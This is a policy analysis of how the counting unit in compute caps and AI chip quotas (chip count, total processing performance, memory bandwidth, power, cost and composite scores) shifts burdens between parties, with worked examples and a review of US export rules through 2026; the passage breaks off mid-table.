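# How the unit of measure in compute caps and chip quotas affects which parties they burden

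## What a compute limit counts, and how the unit shifts the burden

"Compute", short for computing power, means the chips that train and run AI systems and the calculations those chips carry out. A model learns from data during training, and people use the finished model during deployment, or inference. For frontier models, both phases take thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Governments have begun to regulate AI through this hardware, mostly by restricting who may buy the best chips, and researchers have also discussed capping how much compute anyone may have or use.

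Limits on compute are attractive because they are practical to enforce. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect a large installation and a seller can refuse a buyer. They add that compute is quantifiable, meaning that people can measure, report and verify it. This is true of any one measure, but a regulator must still choose among chips, operations, processing performance, memory bandwidth, electric power or a weighted mix of these, and each choice will affect two parties with different hardware differently.

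The counting unit is the quantity in which a rule states its limit and adds up holdings. The counting rule includes the unit, its definitions, weights and exemptions, and the party that must comply. A party's burden is the share of what it holds, or would otherwise have acquired, that it has to give up under the limit. The choice of unit affects this burden, a problem arms-control negotiators also faced with missiles and warheads.

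### The basic units

The smallest unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single calculation, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, while hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations performed each second. Chip makers write "teraFLOPS" for a trillion operations per second. Only the final capital S then distinguishes a speed from a total, so someone drafting a legal text could easily confuse the two.

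A chip's speed means little without its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Epoch AI's AI chip database, *Machine learning hardware*, explains that formats with more bits are more exact but need more storage and compute, and that developers have been moving to lower precision. A chip gets the full speedup only if its circuits support the smaller format, as Qualcomm (2025) notes. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

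Those are dense rates. Neural networks compute with large tables of numbers called matrices, and a chip can skip some of the work where entries are zero. Unlike a dense rate, a sparse rate assumes this skipping. Qualcomm treats the dense figure as the hardware's true performance.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the American export controls on chips, has a unit that deals with both complications. In October 2023, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it replaced an earlier "bits x TOPS" measure with total processing performance, or TPP:

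TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry customarily counts this as two operations. The technical notes in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) specify the rest of the calculation. It takes the highest speed the manufacturer claims, uses dense rates only, and sums over all the processing units on the chip. If a chip supports several precisions, the calculation uses the one with the highest TPP. BIS gives the example of a 4,800 TPP chip, which can perform either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying by the bit length cancels most of the apparent gain from quoting a low-precision speed.

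Nvidia's product page lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOPS for 8-bit operations. That figure assumes sparsity. The rate without sparsity is half as high, or 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster. This dense rate already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so it takes the place of "2 × MacTOPS" in the formula, and multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit rate gives the same TPP because the speed is half as high and the bit length is twice as long. Using the sparse 8-bit figure would give 31,664, doubling the compute counted against every H100 owner.

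An H100-equivalent expresses hardware as the number of H100s that would have the same performance on a stated measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says that TPP can give different ratios between chips but in most cases does not, because speed usually doubles when the bit width halves. The exceptions could matter a good deal to the chips' owners. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits would count as 30% of an H100 by TPP but only 15% by 8-bit speed.

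Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, and it often limits the chip's performance when a model is in use. The H100 has a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and draws up to 700 watts, so a limit on its owner could be set in either unit. The choice of unit already makes a large difference across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that world capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. It also reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled. A rule that allowed 65% growth per quarter would not have restricted those shipments if it counted chips, but it would have cut them by about a sixth if it measured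 computing power in H100-equivalents.

### Caps, quotas and thresholds

A cap is a ceiling on what a party may hold or use. Sastry and colleagues use the term "compute caps" for a hardware version, which physically limits how many chips can be networked together. A quota is an amount that a party may buy, sell or receive in a period. The quota that the United States set in January 2026 for chip sales to China is measured in TPP, according to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026). A threshold is a level above which a party takes on extra duties or needs a licence. One American threshold, from January 2025, would have required exporters to get a licence for certain closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS declined to enforce it and formally removed it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues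 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Limits also differ in how they treat time. They can apply to the hardware a party holds on a given day (a stock), the hardware it acquires over a period (a flow), or the operations it performs in one training run or over a year (a total).

Stock limits, which cap the total chips a company holds, tend to burden incumbents more than newcomers, and flow limits, which cap the chips it adds each year, tend to do the reverse. Suppose an incumbent has 100,000 chips and a newcomer has none. A cap of 150,000 chips lets the newcomer buy 150,000 at once but stops the incumbent after another 50,000. Under a quota of 50,000 chips a year, the newcomer needs two years to reach 100,000, and by then the incumbent could have 200,000.

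How long such a head start lasts depends on how fast chip sales grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held indefinitely, the last two years of sales would make up about 84% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5²), and older holdings would soon matter little. A strict quota slows this growth, though, so older holdings matter for longer.

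A stock is also harder to define than it looks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. That figure is a sum of sales, so it includes chips that still await installation, and Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract chips that owners have retired. This is tolerable for a statistical estimate, but a legal cap must specify the day a chip starts to count and the day it stops.

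A total operation count depends on both chip speed and running time. At its peak 8-bit rate, a single H100 would need about 585,000 days to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H100s would need 58 days, and five thousand would need 117. Actual runs take longer because chips seldom sustain their peak rate. A cap of 10^26 operations per run limits both fleets to the same total, whereas a cap of five thousand chips leaves the smaller fleet unaffected and turns a two-month run into a four-month run for the owner of the larger one.

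### The same two fleets in two units

Suppose party A holds 100,000 chips of 16,000 TPP each, roughly H100s, and party B holds 200,000 chips of 6,000 TPP each. A has 1.6 billion TPP in total and B has 1.2 billion. B is therefore twice the size of A when measured in chips, but three-quarters the size when measured in TPP.

Under an equal ceiling of 150,000 chips, B must give up 50,000 chips, a quarter of its fleet, while A can buy 50,000 more. If A buys the same model again, it ends up with 2.4 billion TPP against B's 0.9 billion. A ceiling of 1.4 billion TPP shifts the burden to A, which must give up 0.2 billion TPP, or 12,500 chips, an eighth of its fleet, while B can add about 33,000 chips.

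Both ceilings lie exactly halfway between the two holdings, so neither number favors a party. Changing a ceiling's level changes how much the parties lose, but not who loses first. A falling chip ceiling starts to limit B at 200,000 chips, well before it limits A, while a falling TPP ceiling limits A first, starting at 1.6 billion. Even when a ceiling is low enough to limit both, the party it limits first loses the larger share. At 80,000 chips, A gives up 20% and B 60%, while at 1 billion TPP, A gives up 37.5% and B about 17%.

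### Dividing the limit, and when the unit cancels out

Allocation rules, which divide a limit among parties, include an equal ceiling, a fixed ratio, and the same percentage cut for each party.

A fixed ratio often starts from present holdings, so that nobody has to scrap anything on the first day. For A and B that means 1 to 2 in chips, or 4 to 3 in TPP. The two versions diverge once the parties replace their hardware. If the ratio is in chips, B can swap its 200,000 weaker chips for A's model and reach 3.2 billion TPP, twice A's total. If the ratio is in TPP, B stays at three-quarters of A's total whatever it buys. So A, which did better with a chip count under the equal ceiling, now does better with TPP, and B now does better with a chip count, provided it can get better chips. Which unit favours which party therefore depends on the allocation rule.

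The choice of unit doesn't affect a percentage cut if each party's own chips are all identical, even if the two parties' chips differ. Suppose A and B must each give up 20% of their chips. A retires 20,000 chips, which hold 20% of its TPP, and B retires 40,000, which hold 20% of its own. A 20% cut written in TPP would lead to the same retirements. Under an equal ceiling, the unit makes no difference only if all the chips counted, across both parties, are identical, or at least if the ratio between the two candidate units is the same for every chip. The ratio of TPP to H100-equivalents is the same for most chips, so choosing between those two units would usually not change what a rule requires.

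Few large fleets are uniform. AI chips last for several years, and Epoch AI thinks that many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Let B keep its 200,000 chips and its 1.2 billion TPP, but let the fleet now consist of 40,000 chips of 16,000 TPP and 160,000 old ones of 3,500 TPP. If a rule orders a 20% cut in chips, B will retire 40,000 of its oldest and lose 0.14 billion TPP, which is under 12% of its processing performance. A has only one kind of chip and loses the full 20%. The gap persists as the cut deepens:

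| Cut in number of chips | TPP lost by A (uniform fleet) | TPP lost by B (mixed fleet, weakest chips first) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 80% | 47% |

A 20% cut in TPP closes this gap, because B loses a fifth of its processing performance whether it sheds the required 0.24 billion TPP by retiring 15,000 of its best chips or about 69,000 of its worst. It would presumably choose which chips to retire based on electricity bills or memory. A rule could also keep the chip count and require each party to retire the same share of every model it owns. That restores equal treatment in every unit, but inspectors would need to be able to tell the models apart.

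B also loses less computing power under the equal ceiling of 150,000 chips when its fleet is mixed. It still retires a quarter of its chips, but the 50,000 weakest hold less than 15% of its TPP. For mixed fleets, the size of the burden therefore depends on whether the loss is measured in chips or in TPP.

### Whom the limit charges

Every limit also applies to a particular party, such as a country or a company, and changing that party can shift the burden even if the unit stays the same. Suppose A and B are countries with the original, uniform fleets. One company owns all of A's 100,000 chips, while ten companies in B own 20,000 each. Under a ceiling of 150,000 chips per country, B would have to give up a quarter of its fleet and A could keep all of its chips. If the ceiling were instead 50,000 chips per company, only A would be affected, and it would lose half its fleet.

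Rented chips may be located in one country, owned by a firm from a second and used by a firm from a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore distinguishes the compute that developers use from the compute they own. According to Epoch AI's import data, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China, but China's share leaves out what Chinese firms rent abroad. Compute Law Blog, citing the Financial Times, describes contracts that give the Chinese company Tencent the use of most of 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips in a data centre near Osaka, through the Japanese provider Datasection. Those chips would count against Japan under a limit by location, but most would count against Tencent under a limit by user.

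The US rule of November 2026 depends on where the chips' users are headquartered. Morrison Foerster describes a licence requirement for chips bound for any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Access through an intermediary counts too, and chips already in place can fall under the rule if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, however, that the obligations fall on the companies that supply the hardware and on those that possess it afterwards, such as data-centre operators outside the United States.

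This threshold applies per data centre, so it matters how an operator divides its chips among buildings. An operator that rents 7,000 H100s in one hall to a single Chinese customer has about nine times the threshold amount, but splitting them equally among ten separate halls would put each hall just under it. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites on a common network that share resources and workloads. Splitting the chips therefore helps only an operator whose sites operate independently.

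A limit of 10^26 operations per training run raises the same issue. A developer that trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds the limit, but a developer that spreads the same total evenly across four models, at 5 × 10^25 each, does not.

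## Units for hardware: chips, processing performance, memory and power

Unlike a limit per training run, a limit on holdings applies regardless of how a developer uses its chips, so it matters how much each chip model counts for in the chosen unit. The table compares eight data-centre chips with Nvidia's H100. For example, the H200's value of 1.43 for memory bandwidth means that a limit in that unit counts one H200 as 1.43 H100s.

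| Chip | Chip count | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1 | 3.41 | 2.39 | 1.48 (whole server) |
| AMD MI300X | 1 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.07 |
| AMD MI325X | 1 | under 1.33 | under 1.94 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1 | 0.76 | 0.96 | – |
| Google TPUv7 | 1 | about 2.3 | – | – |

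The H200, H20 and MI300X rows use specifications that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, compiled for a Shanghai research group. The B300 and 910C rows follow from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It lists the B300 per eight-chip server and puts the H200 about 32% above the 910C in processing power and 50% above it in bandwidth. The MI325X row gives upper bounds because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names it as a chip below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPU figure comes from Epoch AI's comparison of 8-bit speeds. These are secondary sources, not makers' datasheets, and a dash marks a value they do not give.

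Li and colleagues note that Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, so they use an estimate from an outside teardown and allow for a 6% error either way. A treaty that relied on manufacturers' claimed speeds, as the American TPP formula does, would need another source for chips whose makers publish no speeds.

The H20, which Nvidia built for China under the export limits, changes rank the most from one unit to another. It has 15% of the H100's TPP, the lowest in the table, but more memory bandwidth than either the H100 or the 910C. If one owner has 100,000 H100s and another has 100,000 H20s, a cap of 1 billion TPP on each would make the first give up 37% of its chips and let the second add about 322,000. Under a cap of 350,000 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the H20 owner would have to give up an eighth of its chips and the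 H100 owner could keep all of its own.

### Chip count, and what "one chip" means

A chip count is the easiest total to check, because an inspector only has to identify the chips and count them. But it ignores performance, so a B300 counts the same as an H20 despite having nearly 23 times the total processing performance (TPP). The unit therefore favours whoever can buy the best chips and most burdens owners who make up for weak chips by using many of them.

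In June 2025 xAI's Colossus data centre held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, according to IFP. The H100s and H200s, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, made up 87% of the chips but about 72% of the 8-bit processing speed. If required to cut its number of chips, Colossus could therefore have given up Hopper chips first and lost a smaller share of its speed than of its chips.

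Even a simple chip count has to specify whether "chip" means a die or a package. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a package is the finished component, which can hold several dies along with their memory. The H100 and H200 each have one logic die. The B300 has two, and so does the 910C, which joins two dies of the type used in the 910B. Consistent with this, doubling the 910B's speed and bandwidth as given by Li and colleagues yields almost exactly the 910C figures derived from IFP's comparison.

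If a quota counted dies instead of packages, each B300 or 910C would count as two units instead of one, while an H100 would still count as one. The choice of unit also affects how people read supply figures. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Huawei probably used a front company to obtain nearly three million chips made by TSMC for its Ascend 910B. If Huawei put two of them in each 910C, they would yield fewer than 1.5 million finished chips.

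How a rule defines a chip matters a great deal for a per-chip threshold but hardly at all for a total measured in TPP, because the two halves of a package add up to the same whole. Nvidia's B200, also a two-die package, has a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, well above the American limits of 21,000 and 6,500 from January 2026. If a rule treated each die as a separate chip, each would have 18,000 TPP and 4,000 gigabytes per second, and both would fall below the limits.

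Splitting a chip is less useful under a limit on performance density (TPP divided by silicon area), because half a chip has about the same density as the whole. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists performance density as one of the three criteria that BIS adopted in October 2023. The other two are total performance and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

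The package boundary also affects which connections a rule counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines interconnect bandwidth as the total data rate across all of a circuit's inputs and outputs, excluding links to other circuits in the same package. Data exchanged between two dies therefore counts towards the total only if the dies are in separate packages. A limit based on this measure would favour makers with access to advanced packaging.

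### TPP: sparse rates and the highest precision

TPP measures arithmetic and leaves out memory, connections and software. An earlier version of the American rule included the speed at which chips exchange data, but BIS removed it in 2023, as CSET explains. Among parties with equal TPP, those with more memory bandwidth and better networks now have an advantage, because TPP counts neither.

It is easy to get a TPP figure wrong by starting from the wrong speed. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), by the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, says the H200 has 13 times the H20's performance, comparing 3,958 teraFLOPS with 296. The H200 figure is a sparse 8-bit rate, but the H20 figure is dense, since it is exactly twice the 148 teraFLOPS that Li and colleagues give as the H20's dense 16-bit rate. With dense rates for both chips, the ratio is 1,979 to 296, or 6.7 to 1.

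IFP's list has a similar inconsistency. It puts the 16-bit performance of a server with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, at 5 petaFLOP/s, or 625 teraFLOP/s per chip. The A100's dense rate is 312 teraFLOP/s, so that entry uses the sparse rate, while the H200 and B300 entries use dense rates. A rule that copied the list would count A100 owners' chips at about twice their dense rate.

Li and colleagues point out that a sparse rate does no harm if every chip's figure doubles, because the ratios between chips stay the same. But some chips have no circuits for skipping zeros, so their figures would not double, and a sparse unit would raise the charge only for competing chips. The American rule uses dense rates, which avoids this problem but gives a small advantage to owners whose models have the right pattern of zeros. Li and colleagues think the vast majority of workloads lack that pattern.

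Quantisation, which lowers the precision of a model's numbers, raises a harder problem. As Qualcomm explains, it keeps all the elements of a network and stores them in fewer bits, so the gain does not depend on zeros. TPP allows for this as long as speed doubles when the bit length halves, but the B300 breaks that pattern. An eight-chip B300 server performs 36 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 108 at 4 bits, three times as much, according to IFP. Per chip this works out as follows:

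- at 8 bits, 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP
- at 4 bits, 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 TPP

When a chip's TPP differs by precision, the American formula uses the higher value. The B200 has the same 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the B300, but it is only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP is 36,000 at both precisions. A cap of 1 billion TPP would allow about 27,800 B200s or 18,500 B300s. An owner at the cap who computes only at 8 bits would therefore have a third less capacity with the newer B300s than with B200s.

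Whether it is fair to count 4-bit speed depends on how many developers use the 4-bit circuits. At the end of 2025, industry experts told IFP that AI companies were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed for training. Inference benefited only partly. Hopper chips can also store a model in 4-bit form and calculate at 8 bits, which saves memory traffic without 4-bit circuits. IFP therefore considers TPP misleading for comparing chip generations. If 4-bit training becomes normal, the higher figure will be more accurate, and a rule that counted only 8-bit speed would count too little of B300 owners' capacity.

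The choice between TPP and dense 8-bit speed can go unnoticed until someone counts a chip like the B300, which equals 2.3 H200s by 8-bit speed and 3.4 by TPP. In its estimates, CNAS converts AMD's MI325X into H200-equivalents by dense 8-bit speed and Huawei's chips by TPP. Using TPP is reasonable for Huawei's chips because neither its Ascend family nor the H200's Hopper family supports precisions below 8 bits.

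### Peak and achieved performance

The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) bases the American measure on a chip's "theoretical peak" rate, which no real workload reaches. Meta reported using 38 to 43% of peak when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. Chips lose the rest to waiting for data, communication with other chips and imperfect software.

A unit based on peak performance favours skilled operators because it counts the same hardware equally however well it is used. A developer that achieves 45% of peak gets 50% more work out of the same allowance than one that achieves 30%. Owners of Huawei hardware are likely to be at a disadvantage. IFP says that Huawei's chips are less reliable than American ones and run on software that often malfunctions, especially in large clusters. If so, the 910C's figure of 0.76 overstates its useful training capacity, though nobody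 has published a reliable correction.

Idle chips widen the gap between peak and achieved performance. Li and colleagues cite an Alibaba study of 155,410 GPUs over six months, in which the company could allocate only 68% of the GPUs to jobs, partly because of safety reserves. A new scheduling system raised that share to 93%. The increase would not have counted against a cap on peak capacity.

A unit based on achieved performance would end this advantage, but someone would have to choose the test. Depending on that choice, one new chip could count as 30 old ones or about four, before accounting for price. Nvidia has advertised its GB200 as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. IFP divides this by 2 because the test gave only the GB200 credit for 4-bit arithmetic, and by 3.5 because the H200s were poorly networked, which leaves 4.3. Dividing by a further 2.5 to account for price leaves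 1.7. On peak 8-bit speed, the GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H200.

### Memory bandwidth

In the first stage of inference, called prefill, the chip processes the user's input, and its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, called decode, the chip produces the answer piece by piece, and moving the model's data out of memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A limit on memory bandwidth therefore burdens parties that serve many users or run long tasks the most, and it favours those that mainly train models.

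Bandwidth also avoids most of the problems with number formats, because a terabyte per second is the same quantity whether the bytes hold 4-bit or 16-bit numbers. IFP's bandwidth comparison of the H200 and B300 is therefore the same at either precision.

A bandwidth unit leaves out memory capacity, however. The H200 has 43% more bandwidth than the H100 and 76% more memory. Nvidia reports up to twice the H100's inference performance, and IFP attributes the largest gains to cases where a model nearly fills the H100's memory and leaves little room to serve several users at once. For such work, a bandwidth unit understates the H200's performance, which favors its owner.

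The legal definition also determines which memory counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts the total bandwidth between a chip and its dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), whether the memory is inside the package, as in most AI chips, or outside it, as on many graphics cards. Bandwidth to remote memory counts as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, but not both. Memory built into the processor does not count. Groq's LPU, an inference chip, keeps a model's weights in this on-chip memory and moves about 150 terabytes per second, roughly 45 times as much as the H100. Because the LPU has no DRAM bandwidth, a memory bandwidth cap using this definition would not limit how many a party could buy.

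### Power draw

Power is the only one of these units that an outsider can measure without knowing which chips are in the building. Li and colleagues cite work in which external power readings distinguished training, inference and non-AI jobs on H200s with 97% accuracy.

A power limit favours owners of efficient chips, who get more computation from each watt. By IFP's figures, 10 megawatts would run about 980 H200 servers or 660 B300 servers. The B300 owner would have about 52% more 8-bit speed but only 13% more memory bandwidth. Per rated watt, the H20 has about a quarter of the H100's TPP but twice its memory bandwidth.

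The result also depends on where power is measured. An H200 chip is rated at 700 watts, but an eight-chip server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also powers processors, fans and network cards. (The B300's 1.48 in the table compares whole servers for this reason.) Site cooling and electrical losses add to this. Li and colleagues describe a site in Shanghai with ten servers that draw about 54.5 kilowatts. They infer that the whole site uses about 68 kilowatts, and its electrical supply has a design capacity of 180. The same site could therefore count as 54.5, 68 or 180 kilowatts. Metering only the servers leaves out site cooling, while metering the whole site favours owners in cold climates, who need less of it. A limit on supply capacity also counts what owners have reserved for expansion.

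### Purchase cost

A limit on spending needs no technical measure. It favours parties that can buy cheaply, including companies that design their own chips and pay the cost of production rather than a retail price. Buyers of different chips would be closer in performance under the same spending limit than under the same chip limit. IFP finds that an H200 gives 16% more processing power per dollar than a 910C and 32% more bandwidth per dollar. The per-chip differences are 32% and 50%, which implies that an H200 costs about 14% more.

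Prices also reflect policy. The United States adopted a 25% tariff in January 2026 that, according to CNAS, works as an export fee on H200s for China. A Chinese buyer that pays it spends a quarter more on each chip and could hold a fifth fewer under a spending cap. A government subsidy would let a buyer hold more chips if the cap counts only what the buyer itself pays. The cap would also have to specify whether an older chip, such as an H100 from 2023, counts at its original price, its resale price or its replacement cost.

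The result can also depend on which costs a cap counts. Matching the 8-bit speed of one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers, which cost 23% more at the median rental prices in IFP. For a complete cluster, IFP estimates that the H200 buyer pays about 50% more, because the extra chips also need more networking and electricity. A cap on server spending would leave out more than half of that extra cost.

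### Composite scores: the D-PIN SCU

Since every single measure leaves something out, several groups have combined them. The most detailed attempt is the D-PIN standardised compute unit, or D-PIN SCU, which Li and colleagues presented in October 2026 for a network that schedules and sells computing time on mixed hardware. It scores a chip on five dimensions, each relative to the H100:

S = 0.35 × F/989 + 0.20 × M/80 + 0.25 × B/3,350 + 0.15 × I/900 + 0.05 × E

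F is the chip's dense 16-bit speed in teraFLOPS, and M is its memory in gigabytes. B is the memory bandwidth and I is the bandwidth between chips, both in gigabytes per second. E is the chip's speed per watt divided by the H100's. The weights add up to 1, so an H100 scores 1.

For the H20, the five ratios are 0.150, 1.200, 1.194, 1.000 and 0.262. Their weighted sum is 0.75, so an H20 counts as three-quarters of an H100 under this measure, five times its share under TPP. The same calculation gives 0.51 for the Ascend 910B.

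Li and colleagues describe the weights as starting values from industry experience and do not claim to have calibrated them. Other weights are just as easy to defend for a different workload:

| Weights for F, M, B, I and E | H20 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 (published) | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 (favouring arithmetic) | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05 (favouring memory bandwidth) | 1.02 | 0.55 |

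The 910B's score barely changes with the weights, while the H20's ranges from less than half an H100 to slightly more than one. If one party held 100,000 H20s and another 100,000 910Bs, then under the published weights an equal ceiling of 43,000 units would remove about 43% of the first party's fleet and 16% of the second's. Under the arithmetic-heavy weights, the H20 owner would lose nothing and the 910B owner about 4%. Negotiators who agreed to use a composite would therefore still have to settle the dispute over its weights.

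The choice of baseline also matters, and more than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues argue that deciding which chip equals 1.00 is a convention that gives no vendor an advantage. Their proof covers the case where all five reference values change by the same factor, and they concede that uneven changes alter the results. But switching the baseline from one real chip to another nearly always changes the values unevenly. With the published weights and the H20 as the baseline, the 910B scores 1.31 and the H100 scores 3.06. The 910B now counts for more than the H20, and an H100 counts for about three H20s instead of one and a third.

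This happens because the formula adds ratios. If it multiplied them instead, raising each to the power of its weight, the ratio between any two chips' scores would be the same for every baseline. With the H100 at 1, the H20 would score 0.52 and the 910B 0.49. But a chip that scores zero in any dimension, as Groq's LPU does on DRAM bandwidth, would score zero overall.

Kohlenberg's unit for trading compute, an older rival, has a cruder version of the same fault. As Li and colleagues describe it, the unit gives weights of 0.50 to GPU speed, 0.10 to CPU speed, 0.20 to memory and 0.20 to bandwidth. It multiplies these by raw figures (989 teraFLOPS, 120 teraFLOPS, 80 gigabytes and 3,350 gigabytes per second for the H100), adds the results and divides by the H100's total. Bandwidth contributes 670 of the H100's 1,192.5 points, or 56%, despite its nominal weight of 20%. An H20 with the same CPU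 would score 0.76, but it would score 0.20 if bandwidth were measured in terabytes per second.

The D-PIN system then scores each node, a group of chips that work together, by adding up its chip scores and multiplying the sum by a factor for how well the chips are connected. The starting values for this factor are 0.95 for eight fully linked chips and 0.50 for chips that communicate over the public internet. Eight H100s in one server score 7.60. Further factors reduce the total for overheating, faults and time already in use.

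Li and colleagues also publish scores from their own benchmarks, which differ sharply from the formula's scores. The MI300X falls from 1.55 to 0.89, and the 910B rises from 0.51 to 0.74. Li and colleagues take these differences as evidence that datasheets cannot show what a chip will deliver. They may be right, but outsiders cannot reproduce the benchmarks, and a cap that adopted them would count each MI300X 43% lower and each 910B 45% higher.

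Using a market unit for a limit also reverses the incentive to misreport. Someone who sells computing time earns more from a higher score, and the D-PIN system includes spot checks to stop sellers from overstating theirs. An owner under a cap wants a low score, and could let its chips overheat during a test or disconnect them before an inspection. Checks against overstatement would not catch this.

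### Composite Theoretical Performance and Adjusted Peak Performance

In the 1990s, long before they regulated AI chips, American export officials measured computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measure combined the rates of a machine's processors and gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers. The limits were meant for supercomputers going to countries such as China and Russia, but as ordinary processors improved, the limits also restricted makers of commercial servers and workstations. The government raised the limit repeatedly, including from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002.

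In 2006 the United States replaced this measure with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). It counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, multiplies each processor's rate by a weight, and adds the results. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. The total is in weighted teraFLOPS.

The 2023 rules in the Federal Register set the main limit at 70 weighted teraFLOPS. A vector machine reaches it at a peak speed of about 78 teraFLOPS, and a machine with ordinary processors at about 233. The limit was therefore three times as strict for makers and buyers of specialised vector supercomputers as for those who used clusters of standard processors. Officials judged each teraFLOPS of peak speed more useful in a vector machine, and weighted it more heavily, because vector machines came closer to their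 peak on scientific problems.

Exporters of controlled computers must still state the APP on a licence application, according to regulations republished on the website CustomsMobile as of August 2026. APP has little effect on AI hardware because it does not count 8-bit and 16-bit operations. A machine built entirely from chips without 64-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero, however well it trained models. The 2023 rules therefore cover such machines through a separate entry for any computer that contains a chip above the processing limits. A weather-forecasting centre and an AI company can buy machines of similar size and price under the same regulations but face limits measured in different units.

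## Applying the units to United States chip quotas, 2025–2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States issued three rules that limit how much AI hardware certain foreign buyers or users can have. Press reports described a fourth limit that officials were considering. The four limits use different units and burden different parties.

| Limit | Unit | Party charged | Size in H100s or H200s |
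|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | TPP | Country | about 49,900 |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Share of US sales | Chip product | varies with US sales |
| Reported proposal, March 2026 | Chips | Chinese buyer | 75,000 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | TPP | Data centre or linked group | about 758 |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP (15,832), so they are interchangeable in the last column. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists AMD's MI325X at 20,919, which is above both but below Nvidia's B200 (36,000) and B300 (54,000).

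### The AI Diffusion Rule: one cap per country

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified certain conditions. For China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, the rule presumed that licences would be denied. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, received a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. The cap could double if a country's government gave the US government suitable security assurances.

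BIS called the cap a "cumulative maximum installed base", which makes it a limit on a stock. A chip no longer counted once it failed or its owner moved or resold it. But BIS started the count when the rule took effect, so chips that had arrived earlier did not count either. BIS also planned to track each country's progress by adding up the TPP licensed in a calendar year, which is a flow. A regulator that tracks only licences would not notice when a country frees up room by retiring chips.

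The number of chips a country could buy depended heavily on the model:

| Chip bought | Number under the cap | 8-bit speed in H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (petabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,900 | 49,900 | 167 |
| H200 | 49,900 | 49,900 | 240 |
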